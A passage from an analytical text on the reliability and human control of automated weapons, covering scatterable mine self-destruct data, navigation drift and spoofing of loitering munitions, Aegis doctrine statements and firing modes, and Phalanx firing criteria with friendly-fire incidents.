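On paper, American scatterable mines meet a stricter standard than the treaty's. Crews can usually set them to self-destruct after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. According to *Military Operations* (2002), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the Pentagon claimed that self-destruction worked 99.99% of the time. To leave a margin, the Army has mines start to self-destruct at 80% of their set time, so one set for four hours may go off after 3 hours and 12 minutes, and none should remain after four hours.

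The evidence for the claim is a proving-ground test of 66,258 mines, none of which was live after 15 days. By the rule of three, that result puts the failure rate below about 1 in 22,000, which supports the claim of 99.99% under the test conditions. The US paper also describes the mechanism as 99.9999% reliable, but showing that would require testing about three million mines without a failure.

US forces reported using about 118,000 scatterable mines in the 1991 Gulf War, nearly all of them Gators, which aircraft drop in mixed loads of anti-tank and anti-personnel mines. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, about 12 should have remained. But Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), a contractor that cleared one of seven sectors of the battlefield in Kuwait, reported finding 1,977, or 1.7% of all the mines used.

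The Department of Defense objected that the contractor, CMS, had misidentified some of what it found. For example, CMS reported 746 duds of one artillery-fired type, although US forces had fired only 432. GAO replied that the department had offered no alternative data, and that its own program manager had visited the cleanup and judged the contractor's records accurate. Some military experts suggested that US forces had used many more mines than they recorded. Official counts differ, with the US paper putting the total at 165,030, about 47,000 more than the services reported to GAO. Even so, the paper acknowledges that clearance teams later found about 1% of the mines on the field.

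The danger those mines posed matters more than their number. According to the US paper, they had broken on landing and never armed, none exploded after its self-destruct time, and they caused no known civilian or friendly casualties. The treaty's limits apply only to activated mines, so by this account the weapons were well within them. But former CMS staff told GAO they had treated the mines as hazardous. Some believed they had seen Gators explode with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the desert heat.

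Later tests give some support to each side. In one test of 564 mines from Volcano, a system that scatters mines from trucks and helicopters, 66 failed in some way, six by detonating early and one by detonating late. Of the 25 duds that GAO lists among the failures, 24 had never armed and one could still explode, which fits the Pentagon's view that duds are nearly always harmless. But if only 1 mine in 10,000 stayed dangerous, the chance of finding even one among 564 would be about 5%. According to the Army's own field manual, which is less optimistic than the Pentagon's briefings, 2 to 5% of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended. Field manuals also warn that the mines work less reliably on snow, hillsides, hard surfaces and sand, which covers most of Kuwait.

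Most of these numbers are consistent with a true rate of live mines between 1 in 10,000 and a few in 1,000, but the data are too poor to establish the rate. Harmless duds also cause trouble, because nobody who finds one can tell that it is harmless. Army rules require soldiers to treat any mine that outlasts its timer as unexploded ordnance, and disposal teams wait 22 days, about one and a half times the longest timer setting, before approaching a Gator mine.

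GAO found that some commanders were reluctant to use mines on ground that their own troops might have to cross, partly because duds were more common than they had expected and partly because units did not always record where the mines lay. The Tomahawk also went unused because its users doubted its limits.

### When navigation fails

A clock that fails leaves a mine active in a place that someone may at least have recorded. A navigation system that fails can move the whole search somewhere else. Satellite signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground, so a modest transmitter can drown them out. The munition then has to rely on inertial navigation, which measures its own accelerations and adds them up to estimate how far it has moved. Small errors add up too. If an accelerometer has a constant error *b*, the position error after a time *t* is about

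½ × *b* × *t*²

A cheap accelerometer with an error of a thousandth of the acceleration of gravity puts the computed position off by about 18 meters after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. Suppose the box measures 4 by 5 km, which gives the 20 square km of the earlier example. A munition that is 1.8 km off spends more than a third of its search outside the box, even though its computed position stays inside the whole time.

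Planners could allow for drift by keeping the munition 1.8 km from every edge of its search area, but that would leave a strip of only 0.4 by 1.4 km to search. They could also program the munition to abort whenever it loses the satellite signal. An enemy could then defeat it with a cheap jammer, so a military that expects jamming has a strong reason to let the munition continue without the signal. Matching camera images of the ground to stored images can correct the drift, although this works less well over water, at night or over a city that shelling has changed.

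Spoofing is worse than jamming because an enemy's false satellite signals can keep the munition's computed position inside the permitted area after the munition has left it, with no indication of an error. The ICRC lists spoofing among the reasons autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime. Militaries publish little about how often spoofing succeeds against these munitions, so outsiders cannot quantify the risk.

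At that point, only the timer and the fuel supply still limit where the munition can go. A munition that flies at 120 km/h with an hour's fuel can reach any point within 120 km of its launcher, an area of about 45,000 square km, more than 2,000 times the size of the box.

A moored naval mine that breaks its cable can also drift out of the area where its owners laid it and warned ships about it. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines requires an anchored contact mine to become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and an unanchored one to become harmless within an hour after its owners lose control of it. Disarming a weapon as soon as it leaves its permitted area is also a sensible rule for flying munitions, if they can detect that they have left.

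### When civilians move into the box

Even if the navigation and the clock both work, the number of look-alikes in the box can change after launch. Suppose the 20 square km box holds one look-alike when the munition arrives, and a road brings in six more each hour. At the same 2% error rate, the munition encounters about two look-alikes in a ten-minute search, and the expected number of wrong strikes is 0.04. In an hour's search of the same area, it encounters about seven, and the expected number rises to 0.14. If the flight to the box takes 40 minutes, the planners' picture of the road is also at least 40 minutes old when the search begins, and people flee along different roads once fighting starts.

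Scattered mines have the same weakness, and it lasts longer. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian state media published images of mines. Three weapons experts consulted by the investigative group Bellingcat thought they were American Gator anti-tank mines. CBS News could not verify the images, and US Central Command declined to comment. Gator mines respond to the magnetic field of a large vehicle, but an adviser at Human Rights Watch warned CBS News that other kinds of vehicle could set them off. They can also explode when someone moves them. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, relayed a report that a man had died after picking up a mine that landed near his car.

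Gator mines have the same timer settings of 4 hours, 48 hours and 15 days that US forces used in 1991, according to The War Zone's *Is the U.S. Dropping Anti-Tank Mines to Stop Iranian Missile Launchers* (2026). These timers prevent deaths that would come months or years later, but they do much less to prevent deaths in the first days, because a mine stays dangerous until its timer runs out. Much therefore depends on where the mines land. A memo signed by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth left limits on landmines to case-by-case decisions, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked whether US forces had used Gators in Iran and what they had done to keep them out of populated areas.

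The ICRC argues that, in law, an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, just as several rules on mines apply from the moment soldiers lay them. The user therefore has to judge every possible strike in advance, accounting for any change that he or she could reasonably foresee. For a ten-minute search, that may mean knowing the morning's traffic on one road, while for a mine with a 15-day setting, it means foreseeing how other people will move through the area during two weeks of war.

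## Turning rules of engagement into Aegis settings

Crews set a mine's timer and a Harpy's search area before launch, with only a few settings to choose from. The crew of a modern warship can write far more detailed limits, test them against the traffic around the ship, and switch them on or off in seconds. The US Navy does this with Aegis, the combat system that controls the missiles on its cruisers and destroyers. Crews write these limits as doctrine statements, if-then rules that assign an automatic response to certain radar tracks. The statements must implement the ship's rules of engagement, its orders on when and against whom it may use force. Commanders write those orders for people, in terms such as "hostile intent", which the crew must translate into numbers for the computer.

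### From radar track to missile launch

Aegis connects a ship's radar to its weapons against aircraft, ships and submarines. It entered service in 1983, and by 2018 more than 80 US Navy warships had it, according to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018). A US Navy fact file describes the combat system of the Arleigh Burke destroyers as "centered on" Aegis and its SPY-1 radar.

*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper by a US Navy commander, describes the steps from detection to launch. They go roughly as follows:

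1. The radar picks up an echo. It can search, follow more than 100 targets and guide missiles, all at the same time.
2. Aegis opens a track for the object and classifies it by type, position, motion, identity and IFF reply.
3. The Command and Decision computer compares the track with the doctrine statements that the crew has switched on.
4. If the track looks like a threat, Aegis calculates a firing solution, meaning when and where to send an interceptor so that it meets the target.
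5. Aegis selects a weapon.
6. Depending on the settings, Aegis either waits for a person's approval or goes ahead and launches.

All this has to happen quickly because the curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile until it is close. A radar antenna at height *h*₁ can see an object at height *h*₂ out to a distance of about

4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) km

with both heights in meters. For an antenna 16 m above the water and a missile 4 m above it, that is 4.12 × (4 + 2), or about 25 km. A missile that flies just below the speed of sound, at 300 m/s, covers the distance in 82 seconds, and a supersonic one at 800 m/s needs only 31. A Navy training text, *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, puts the time between detecting an anti-ship missile and engaging it at less than a minute.

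### Who writes the statements

Aegis doctrine is a set of instructions that the crew types into a console for the computer to carry out. A Navy specification for technical manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, refers to "manual insertion" of doctrine into the combat system "to adjust and select automated system reactions" to threats. In most military writing, "doctrine" means guidance for people. For example, a Navy training presentation, *Fighting Doctrine (Notebook)*, uses the term for the many publications that together form a how-to manual for fighting the ship. An officer who reads a manual can see when it does not fit the situation, whereas the Aegis computer carries out its doctrine literally.

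According to Montgomery, who cites a 1987 engineering article by John Gersh, a statement can refer to a track's range, bearing, altitude, course and speed, whether it is inbound or outbound, and its closest point of approach, which is how near it will pass if it keeps going the same way. A statement can also refer to the track's identity, its IFF reply, and whether the object is in the air, on the surface or underwater.

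Captain Pete Galluch, who commanded the Navy's Aegis training center in Dahlgren, Virginia, told Scharre how crews write the statements. Months before a deployment, a doctrine review board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted Aegis personnel studies the expected missions, the intelligence and the region, then recommends statements to the captain, who approves them. A destroyer bound for the Western Pacific may have different statements from one bound for the Persian Gulf, because Chinese and Iranian missiles differ. Montgomery writes that crews should update the statements whenever the ship moves to another region.

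Scharre contrasts this with Patriot as it was in 2003. Patriot operators could choose among a handful of modes, but designers had written the rules for those modes years earlier. On an Aegis ship, the people who set the limits know the mission and will be on board when the limits matter. But if every ship has its own statements, a clean record on one ship provides little evidence about the statements on another.

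### Testing the statements and switching them on

When the ship arrives in its area of operations, the crew disables the weapons, switches on the statements and watches whether anything nearby would have triggered a launch. This is about as realistic as a test can be, since the ship will defend itself among the same airliners, fishing boats and coastlines. But a test in which no harmless track meets a statement gives less assurance than the rule of three suggests, because many of the tracks will be the same airliners repeating their daily routes, which are not independent trials.

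The test can show that a statement would make Aegis fire at harmless traffic, but not whether Aegis would miss an attack, because nobody is attacking. To check for missed attacks, the crew has to rely on simulated threats and on intelligence about how enemy missiles fly.

Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, though he or she can delegate this authority in writing to the tactical action officer, who runs the watch in the ship's combat center. Galluch had 18 years of experience and had served on three Aegis ships before commanding one. He told Scharre he was comfortable sailing for months with no active doctrine, as long as he had it "set up and tested and ready to go".

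Leaving the doctrine off most of the time exposes fewer friendly and civil aircraft to it, as with a defensive gun that the crew switches on only during attacks. The risk to these aircraft falls somewhat less than the hours of use do, because damaged aircraft flying home without a working IFF set are more common during a battle than on an average day.

Crews group their doctrine statements into two categories. They use non-saturation doctrine when they can examine each possible threat, and saturation doctrine when an attack has more missiles than people can handle. Galluch would have a full set of statements ready for a major war that he could activate with one button, and his crew would already have tested how the statements overlap.

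Overlaps can cause problems even if each statement is sensible. Suppose one statement requires a person's approval to fire at aircraft without an IFF reply, and another allows automatic fire at anything low and fast. A low, fast aircraft that doesn't reply meets both, and the crew needs to know which takes precedence. With 10 statements that a crew can switch on individually, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. With three fixed packages there are only eight, which a crew can realistically test. Montgomery interviewed Aegis operators and found that many of their doubts about automatic operation came from not understanding how the statements interact. The rest came from the radar, which can show objects that do not exist and miss real ones.

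### From manual to Auto-Special

Scharre describes four settings, which differ in how much of an engagement Aegis handles by itself:

| Setting | What Aegis does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays the track | Works through the firing solution and fires |
| Semi-Auto | Generates part of the firing solution | Decides whether to fire |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | Must still take a positive action before launch |
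| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets the statement | Can intervene to stop the engagement |

Under the Pentagon's definition, only Auto-Special makes Aegis an autonomous weapon system, because in the other settings nothing launches without a person's decision.

The names come from Scharre, and Montgomery confirms the substance in more general terms. She writes that Aegis can go from detection to launch without human intervention while an operator monitors it, but the Navy deliberately puts a human break before the engagement. The operators she interviewed regarded the decision to use lethal force as the commanding officer's.

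The captain can give the ship different levels of autonomy against different types of target, such as Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which leave less time to react.

Scharre watched Galluch's sailors demonstrate each setting in a simulator. A manual shot took well under a minute, Semi-Auto cut that by more than half, and Auto-Special fired within a few seconds. Scharre asked why a captain would need anything else when manual firing is so fast. Galluch replied that manual control works against one or two threats, but that only ten or twelve people are on watch, and they can miss things because they may also be directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting small boats. Suppose that a manual engagement takes 40 seconds and the watch can deal with only one track at a time. If eight subsonic missiles appear together at 25 km, the watch has 82 seconds, which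 is enough time to engage two of them.

### The key that stops a launch

Whatever the doctrine, a missile cannot leave the ship unless someone has turned a key in the Fire Inhibit Switch. If the key is out or in the position that shows a red light, no voltage reaches the launch circuit. Turning it to the right changes the light to green and allows the weapons to fire. Montgomery writes that the switch controls the vertical missile launchers, while Scharre writes that it covers all the ship's weapons. The switch also lets crews test their doctrine statements safely at sea.

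In the simulator, the tactical action officer kept the key at red even after Galluch activated Auto-Special. He turned it to green on Galluch's order and back to red as soon as the missile launched. Aegis could therefore fire on its own for only a few seconds. In a last demonstration, the sailors let Aegis fire automatically and then pressed a button to destroy the simulated missile in flight.

The key does not depend on the radar or the software, so it still works when either is wrong. But it blocks necessary shots along with mistaken ones. Montgomery opens her paper with a fictional destroyer on a peacetime patrol near a Chinese base in the South China Sea. The key is off and the crew has set Aegis to require permission to fire. Supersonic missiles arrive, and by the time the crew sounds the alarm, the missiles are less than five seconds from hitting the ship. She argues that faster missiles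 are making it dangerous to use people as a backstop for a system they do not trust.

Her scenario also shows why captains accept that danger. She notes that an accidental launch on such a patrol could look like an American attack and increase the risk of a conflict with China. A live Auto-Special doctrine protects the ship if an attack comes, but in peacetime it mostly exposes the ship to accidents. Galluch described captains as constantly balancing their readiness to fire against the chance of firing by accident.

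### A worked translation

Real doctrine statements are secret, so all the settings and tracks in this example are invented. Suppose that a ship near a hostile coast has orders to defend itself against incoming missiles without firing at friendly or civil aircraft. The review board has to turn each part of the order into something that the radar or the IFF equipment can measure:

| Part of the order | Setting (invented) |
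|---|---|
| Defend the ship | Range under 40 km |
| The threat is from the hostile coast | Bearing between 030° and 120° |
| Incoming | Closest point of approach under 3 km |
| Missiles | Speed over 240 m/s and altitude under 1,000 m |
| Spare friendly and civil aircraft | No valid IFF reply |

If an air track meets all of these conditions at once, Aegis fires in Auto-Special. Now suppose that four tracks appear:

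| Track | Bearing | Range | Altitude | Speed | Closest approach | IFF reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile | 075° | 25 km | 4 m | 300 m/s | 0 km | None | Accepted |
| Climbing airliner | 060° | 35 km | 3,500 m | 190 m/s | 2 km | Civil | Rejected |
| Returning friendly jet | 090° | 20 km | 150 m | 260 m/s | 1 km | None (failed) | Wrongly accepted |
| Steeply diving missile | 080° | 21 km | 15,000 m | 900 m/s | 0 km | None | Wrongly rejected |

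The sea-skimming missile is what the board had in mind, and it meets every condition.

The airliner is in the right sector and will pass almost over the ship, but it fails on altitude, speed and IFF. Any one of these failures is enough to reject it, so it remains safe even if its transponder breaks. Shortly after takeoff it was below 1,000 m, but it would still have failed on speed, because airliners at that height fly far slower than 240 m/s. Scharre argues that Aegis with well-written doctrine would not have fired at the airliner that the crew of USS Vincennes mistook for a fighter and shot down in 1988.

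The friendly jet is returning to an aircraft carrier, flying low to avoid enemy radar, and its IFF set has failed. Aegis measures the jet correctly, and the jet still meets the statement's criteria. Once Aegis fires, an interceptor that averages 900 m/s closes on the jet at 1,160 m/s, so someone has about 17 seconds to realize the mistake and press the abort button. Crews can also make this mistake without Auto-Special, as when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in 2024.

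The diving missile is the most dangerous of the four and fails only the altitude test. It descends at 45 degrees, so Aegis would accept the track when the missile drops below 1,000 m, with about 1.4 km left to travel. At 900 m/s, that takes 1.6 seconds, which is far too little time to stop it.

### Repairing the statement

The board can cover the diving missile by adding a second statement for tracks above 5,000 m that are inbound, silent and faster than 600 m/s. No airliner in service flies that fast, so the new statement adds almost no risk to civil traffic. Removing the altitude limit from the original statement would also catch the missile, but an airliner with a broken transponder would then be protected only by its speed. Airliners cruise at about 250 m/s, which is above the original statement's speed threshold.

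The friendly jet is harder to protect because it resembles a missile on every condition in the statement. If the board raises the minimum speed to 280 m/s, the system won't fire on the jet, but it also won't fire on slower enemy missiles. If the board lowers the altitude limit to 50 m, the system won't fire on a missile cruising at 150 m until it descends for its final approach. Adding a condition to a statement can only reduce the number of tracks that meet it, so it can prevent wrongful shots but can also cause missed threats. Adding another statement can catch more threats but can also cause wrongful shots.

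The board can do better by keeping Auto-Special below 50 m and using Auto SM between 50 and 1,000 m, so that a person has to approve a shot at the jet. There is time for this because the radar detects higher objects sooner. By the formula above, it detects an object at 150 m from about 67 km away, and a missile at that height flying at 300 m/s needs more than three and a half minutes to arrive. Aegis would then fire automatically only at tracks that leave too little time for a person to decide. A friendly jet at 40 m would still be in danger, but far fewer jets fly that low.

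### How "hostile intent" becomes speed and heading

US forces may defend themselves against a hostile act or against hostile intent, which their rules define as the threat of imminent use of force. Intent depends on the other side's plans, which no sensor measures. *An Operational Computer Program to Control Self Defense Surface Missile System Operations* (Roe, 1991) describes the criteria engineers used instead in another US Navy system, which controls short-range Seasparrow missiles. In one phase of an engagement, the system determines "the hostile intent of detected tracks" from the selected doctrine and rules of engagement. The program first selects tracks by identity, type, closest point of approach, position, motion and emissions. It then ranks each threat by how much time remains to engage it, based on its range, closing speed, heading and ability to turn.

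This works well for missiles, because an object flying at 300 m/s a few meters above the water toward a warship is almost certainly attacking it. It works much less well for aircraft, whose pilots can approach a ship for many reasons. In April 2016, Russian Su-24 jets made repeated low passes close to the Aegis destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic Sea. The ship did not fire. Its captain could consider that the two countries were at peace and that Russian pilots often harass foreign ships, neither of which appears in a track's speed or heading.

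Rules of engagement may also require a crew to warn an aircraft before firing. A statement that uses only the track's motion and IFF reply leaves out whether anyone sent a warning, whether the pilot heard it, and what the pilot answered.

People can put some of this judgment back by changing the track's identity, which is a separate entry from its IFF reply. In Roe's system, the program cancels a weapon assignment if the track's identity changes to "friend". An operator can also order the system to hold fire or to break off an engagement. A sailor who recognizes a returning jet by radio could save it by correcting its identity, if there is time. Roe writes that the whole sequence from detection to engagement typically takes 20 to 70 seconds, and describes the operator as "very busy".

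The settings can also become outdated. Rules of engagement can change in the middle of an operation, as can weapons control orders, which set how sure a crew must be before it fires. But a doctrine statement stays the same until someone edits it or switches it off. If headquarters announces a ceasefire, the crew has to work out which statements no longer match its orders.

### Automating the rules themselves

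In his Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Rules of Engagement Policies Automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System*, Sanders (2009) proposed automating more of this work. He designed a unit that would store rules of engagement as conditions and actions, compare them with incoming data and a database about weapons and sensors, and output "Shoot", "Don't Shoot" or "Wait". The thesis presents no working system or test results. Ballistic missiles are a relatively favorable case for automation because little else moves as they do, and Sanders thought people would have time only to override the computer.

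He offered ten sample policies. One allows a shot if three sources provide intercept data, or if two do and an authorized operator overrides the requirement for a third. Others require the intercept to occur within a preset window and at a set distance from foreign airspace other than the enemy's. The interceptor must also have at least an 80% chance of success, and the database must be no more than ten days old.

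Several of these address harm that the four-track statement does not cover. The geographic limits, for example, protect people below the intercept. The three-source rule would not protect the friendly jet, because three good radars would all detect it without showing whose it was.

The wording of the sample policies also creates a translation problem. Sanders phrases each one as "Shoot if", including the one about the age of the database. A computer that applied that policy literally would fire at anything as long as its data were fresh. He clearly means the conditions as requirements, since he calls them constraints and writes that the three-source policy "needs to be met". But his sample table of machine-readable rules pairs "Three sources provide intercept data" with the action "Shoot". A programmer has to add the "only" that a human reader infers without noticing.

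In Sanders's design, the President, the Secretary of Defense, regional commanders and lawyers would help write the policies, and a maintainer would load them into the system. An operator would monitor the system, and senior leaders could override it. The last of the ten policies allows a shot if higher leadership "does not override system", so the system can fire without a leader's approval if the leader is asleep or the radio link is down. In Auto SM, by contrast, nothing launches until a person acts. Sanders lists conflicts between policies as future work and asks whether the system or a person should resolve them.

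### Directives written in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) is more concerned with keeping someone responsible when a weapon acts faster than people can follow, or so slowly that they stop paying attention. She adapts the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they want in case they later cannot decide. Her "advance control directive" would let a commander do the same before deploying an autonomous system. She does not set out specific legal requirements.

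The directive would describe the system and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather in which it may operate, and the missions and settings that the commander authorizes. It would also record the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and state which behavior the manufacturer is responsible for and which the commander is. Before signing, the commander would rehearse with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would slow down simulations of fast systems and speed up those of slow ones so that people could examine each decision at a manageable pace.

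Aegis crews already do much of this. The review board plans in advance, the captain approves the result, and any delegation is in writing. Devitt's directive would add a record of the reasons behind the settings, which investigators could examine after a wrongful engagement. The computer would still act only on the settings, so if a commander wrote that sparing friendly aircraft matters more than stopping every missile, someone would have to turn that preference into a speed limit or a choice between Auto SM and Auto-Special.

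Devitt cites "a wealth of evidence" from health care that advance directives do not improve the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and earlier conversations seldom go deep enough to cover what happens. She argues that machines, unlike patients, can have a limited set of functions and will not change their minds about a directive. That makes a weapon more predictable, but it does not help when the directive is wrong, since an autonomous system with the original four-track statement would fire at the friendly jet every time.

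Under Devitt's proposal, people would decide everything before the system acts and review its records afterward. A commander would be responsible only after deciding freely, with the relevant facts and the ability to foresee the likely consequences. Aegis also keeps a person at the key during the engagement. But Devitt's directives are meant for periods when a system is out of contact or people cannot intervene, so nobody could call off the shot at the jet during those 17 seconds.

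## Phalanx firing criteria at close range

The Phalanx, which shoots at whatever gets past the ship's missiles, relies on a few built-in tests, whereas an Aegis crew can rewrite its doctrine statements for every voyage. According to public descriptions, the Phalanx's crew can change little apart from the speed limits and the mode. The gun also ignores IFF, so it will target a friendly aircraft that passes the tests. Navies accept such crude criteria mainly because the gun is effective only within about a mile.

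### From first echo to cease-fire

The gun, its two radars and its computer share one mount, which needs little from the ship except electricity and cooling water. General Dynamics' *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2024), the manufacturer's brochure, calls the Phalanx the only weapon of its type in service that performs every step of an engagement on its own. Several of the distances below come from NavWeaps, a reference site on naval guns, and apply to the Block 1 version of 1988. In automatic mode, an engagement goes roughly as follows.

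1. The search radar sweeps the surroundings, filters out echoes from things that are not moving, and measures each contact's bearing, range, speed, heading and altitude.
2. The computer tests each contact against its threat criteria. It ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 m.
3. The mount swings toward a target at 100 degrees a second or more, and a second radar with a much narrower view takes over at roughly 8 km.
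4. The computer holds fire until it calculates that the chance of a hit is at its highest, and then the gun fires.
5. The track radar follows the outgoing shells as well as the target, and the computer shifts the aim until the two meet.
6. The computer assesses from the radar data whether the target is still a threat.
7. If it is not, the gun stops firing and can turn to another target. Early guns fired continuously or in bursts of 60 or 100 rounds, while Block 1 matches the length of the burst to the type of target.

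Published figures for the range at which the gun opens fire vary from 3,600 m down to about 2,000 m. The lower figure fits the ballistics. The shells leave the barrel at about 1,110 m/s and take at least 1.3 seconds to reach their effective range of about 1,490 m. A missile flying at 300 m/s covers 400 m in that time, so to hit it at that range, the gun has to fire when the missile is about 1,900 m away.

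That missile takes 30 seconds to reach the ship from 9,100 m but 5 seconds from 1,490 m. At 4,500 rounds a minute, the gun can fire about 370 rounds in those 5 seconds. A supersonic missile at 800 m/s covers the 1,490 m in under 2 seconds, which leaves time for about 140 rounds.

### What the computer counts as a threat

The exact thresholds are not public, and even the gun's range appears as "Classified" in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, an older fact sheet. Unofficial descriptions agree on three tests:

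- **Range.** The contact must be getting closer. The computer discards anything that is moving away.
- **Course.** The contact must be heading for the ship, or must still be able to turn and hit it.
- **Speed.** The contact must be flying faster than a minimum and slower than a maximum. Operators can adjust both within the system's limits.

The course test rules out fewer objects than it seems to. An object that flies at speed *v* and can accelerate sideways at *a* turns in a circle of radius *v*²/*a*. At 300 m/s and ten times the acceleration of gravity, that radius is about 920 m. A missile whose present course would take it past the ship at a distance of 500 m can still turn and hit if it has more than about 820 m to go before its closest point. If the computer assumes anything like this agility, a jet whose pilot intends only to fly past nearby also meets the test until the last few seconds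 before its closest point.

The crew therefore has to provide most of the protection for friendly aircraft, by keeping them away or by choosing the mode. In automatic mode, the gun fires without further approval. In manual mode, the computer still finds and tests the target and recommends firing, but an operator has to fire the gun. On standby, the gun has power but will not shoot. Operators choose the mode from a panel near the mount or one in the ship's combat center. The newest version, Block 1B, adds an infrared camera. RTX, which makes the Phalanx, says operators can use the camera to identify targets by sight before engaging them. The camera also extends the gun's original use to include firing at small boats.

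### Why navies accept so simple a test

The usual argument for the gun is its short range. Its 1,490 m radius covers about 7 square km, compared with the 120 square km that the loitering munition in the earlier example searched in an hour. Few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at several hundred meters a second within that area, and pilots know to stay out of it. The short warning time and the crew's presence on the same ship are also arguments for the gun.

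The crew's presence is only a limited safeguard, though, because an early gun fired a 100-round burst in 2 seconds, hardly enough time to notice a mistake and act on it.

Phalanx's short range is also an imperfect limit, because its shells keep flying past the distance at which they are effective. They are solid metal darts with no explosive charge, and when fired at a high enough angle they can travel about 5,500 m before falling into the sea. A circle of that radius covers 95 square km, nearly 14 times the area in which the gun can reliably hit a missile. The range, course and speed tests do not check what lies behind the target. When the Army uses the same gun to protect bases on land, it fires shells that destroy themselves in flight to reduce the danger to people below.

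### The falling drone and USS Iwo Jima

On 11 October 1989, the cargo ship USS El Paso was practicing with its Phalanx about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. Rounds from the gun struck the bridge of the amphibious assault ship USS Iwo Jima, which was also in the exercise. They killed its navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injured a petty officer. The Navy at first mentioned only "unidentified objects" from El Paso's gun. According to later accounts, the gun had already hit its target drone and fired at it again as it fell toward the sea.

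The falling drone very probably still met the firing criteria, because a wreck keeps most of its speed for a while. A drone that loses power at a height of 100 m while flying at 150 m/s takes about 4.5 seconds to reach the water and can travel almost 700 m in that time, still moving fast and getting closer. The radar measures motion, and a dead drone at first moves much like one diving at the ship. As the drone fell, the barrels had to follow it down toward the horizon, where other ships are, and Iwo Jima was in the line of fire.

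If designers made the computer count a target as destroyed sooner, the gun would fire less at wreckage. That would reduce the danger to nearby ships but increase the danger to its own. In February 1983, the frigate USS Antrim hit a target drone with its Phalanx at close range. The wreckage bounced off the water into the ship and started a fire, killing a civilian instructor.

### Chaff between USS Jarrett and USS Missouri

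On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi positions with the frigate USS Jarrett two to three miles off its port side. Missouri fired chaff, clouds of metal strips meant to draw radar-guided missiles away from a ship. Jarrett's Phalanx, in automatic mode, fired a short burst at the chaff. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents*, about four rounds hit Missouri. They had lost most of their energy, and all but one bounced off. The other went through a thin metal wall and a guest cabin. Nobody was hurt.

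Accounts differ on what set off the alarm. The U.S. Department of Defense describes the burst as part of the engagement in which a British destroyer, HMS Gloucester, shot down an Iraqi Silkworm missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* separates the two events. It reports that Jarrett's gun did not fire at the Silkworm that morning because the missile was out of range, and that the burst came in the afternoon, after another British ship saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned of a missile. This second account is probably the better one because it is more detailed and explains why Gloucester plays no part in the later alarm. If it is right, no missile was in the air when the gun fired.

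Chaff drifts with the wind, so it should have failed the speed test. The Pentagon's account describes the firing as a malfunction without giving a cause. This is a guess, but the radar may have registered the chaff as an approaching missile because a cartridge moves quickly before it bursts and the thousands of tumbling strips return a confused echo.

Missouri, a battleship with more than 1,500 people aboard, was behind the chaff. Ships fire chaff close to themselves, so anyone who shoots at chaff is likely to be shooting toward the ship that launched it. If targets appeared in random directions, a stray burst would seldom have gone toward Missouri, because the ship is 270 m long and from 4 km away fills at most about 4 degrees of the horizon, or 1% of the full circle. The danger came from using both weapons at once, and neither was doing anything unusual for its type.

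### The tow plane and the destroyer Yugiri

The Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6E Intruder with its Phalanx on 4 June 1996, during a naval exercise about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. The Intruder, from the carrier USS Independence, was towing a target for the gun. Newdick (2021), in *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, reports that the aircraft was flying at 700 feet and 340 knots (about 175 m/s). The gun hit the center of the fuselage and set the engines on fire. Both aviators ejected, and a boat from Yugiri picked them up within minutes.

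The Intruder met all the firing criteria, although it was the wrong target. It was flying low and fast toward the ship, and no test of range, course or speed can distinguish an aircraft from a target it is towing at the same speed. What lay behind the aircraft did not matter, because the crew had to avoid hitting the aircraft itself.

Only timing could protect the aircraft towing the target. American officials said that the target trailed about 2.5 miles behind, while a Japanese defense official said the cable was 100 m long. If the Americans were right, the target followed 23 seconds after the aircraft, which gave the crew ample time to let the aircraft pass before allowing the gun to fire. On a 100 m cable, the gap would have been 0.6 seconds, and the exercise would have been reckless from the start.

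Officials first suspected a mechanical failure in the gun but later attributed the accident to human error. The investigation concluded that Yugiri's gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the Intruder had left the gun's engagement zone. Japan temporarily banned live ammunition in exercises. Newdick notes that the cameras on later versions help operators avoid such mistakes, though this depends on someone checking the image before giving the order.

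### USS Stark and the gun that did not fire

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage pilot fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, apparently mistaking it for an Iranian ship. Stark had a Phalanx but never fired it, and both missiles hit, killing 37 sailors.

According to a reconstruction of the attack published by the U.S. Naval Institute, the ship's sensors detected the Mirage's radar locking on to Stark at 21:02. At 21:03, a radar operator asked to send the pilot a standard warning, and the tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, told him to wait. The Mirage turned toward the ship at 21:05 and launched its first missile at 21:07, from 22.5 nautical miles away. The crew put the Phalanx on standby at 21:08. The first missile hit at 21:09, and the second followed 20 to 30 seconds later.

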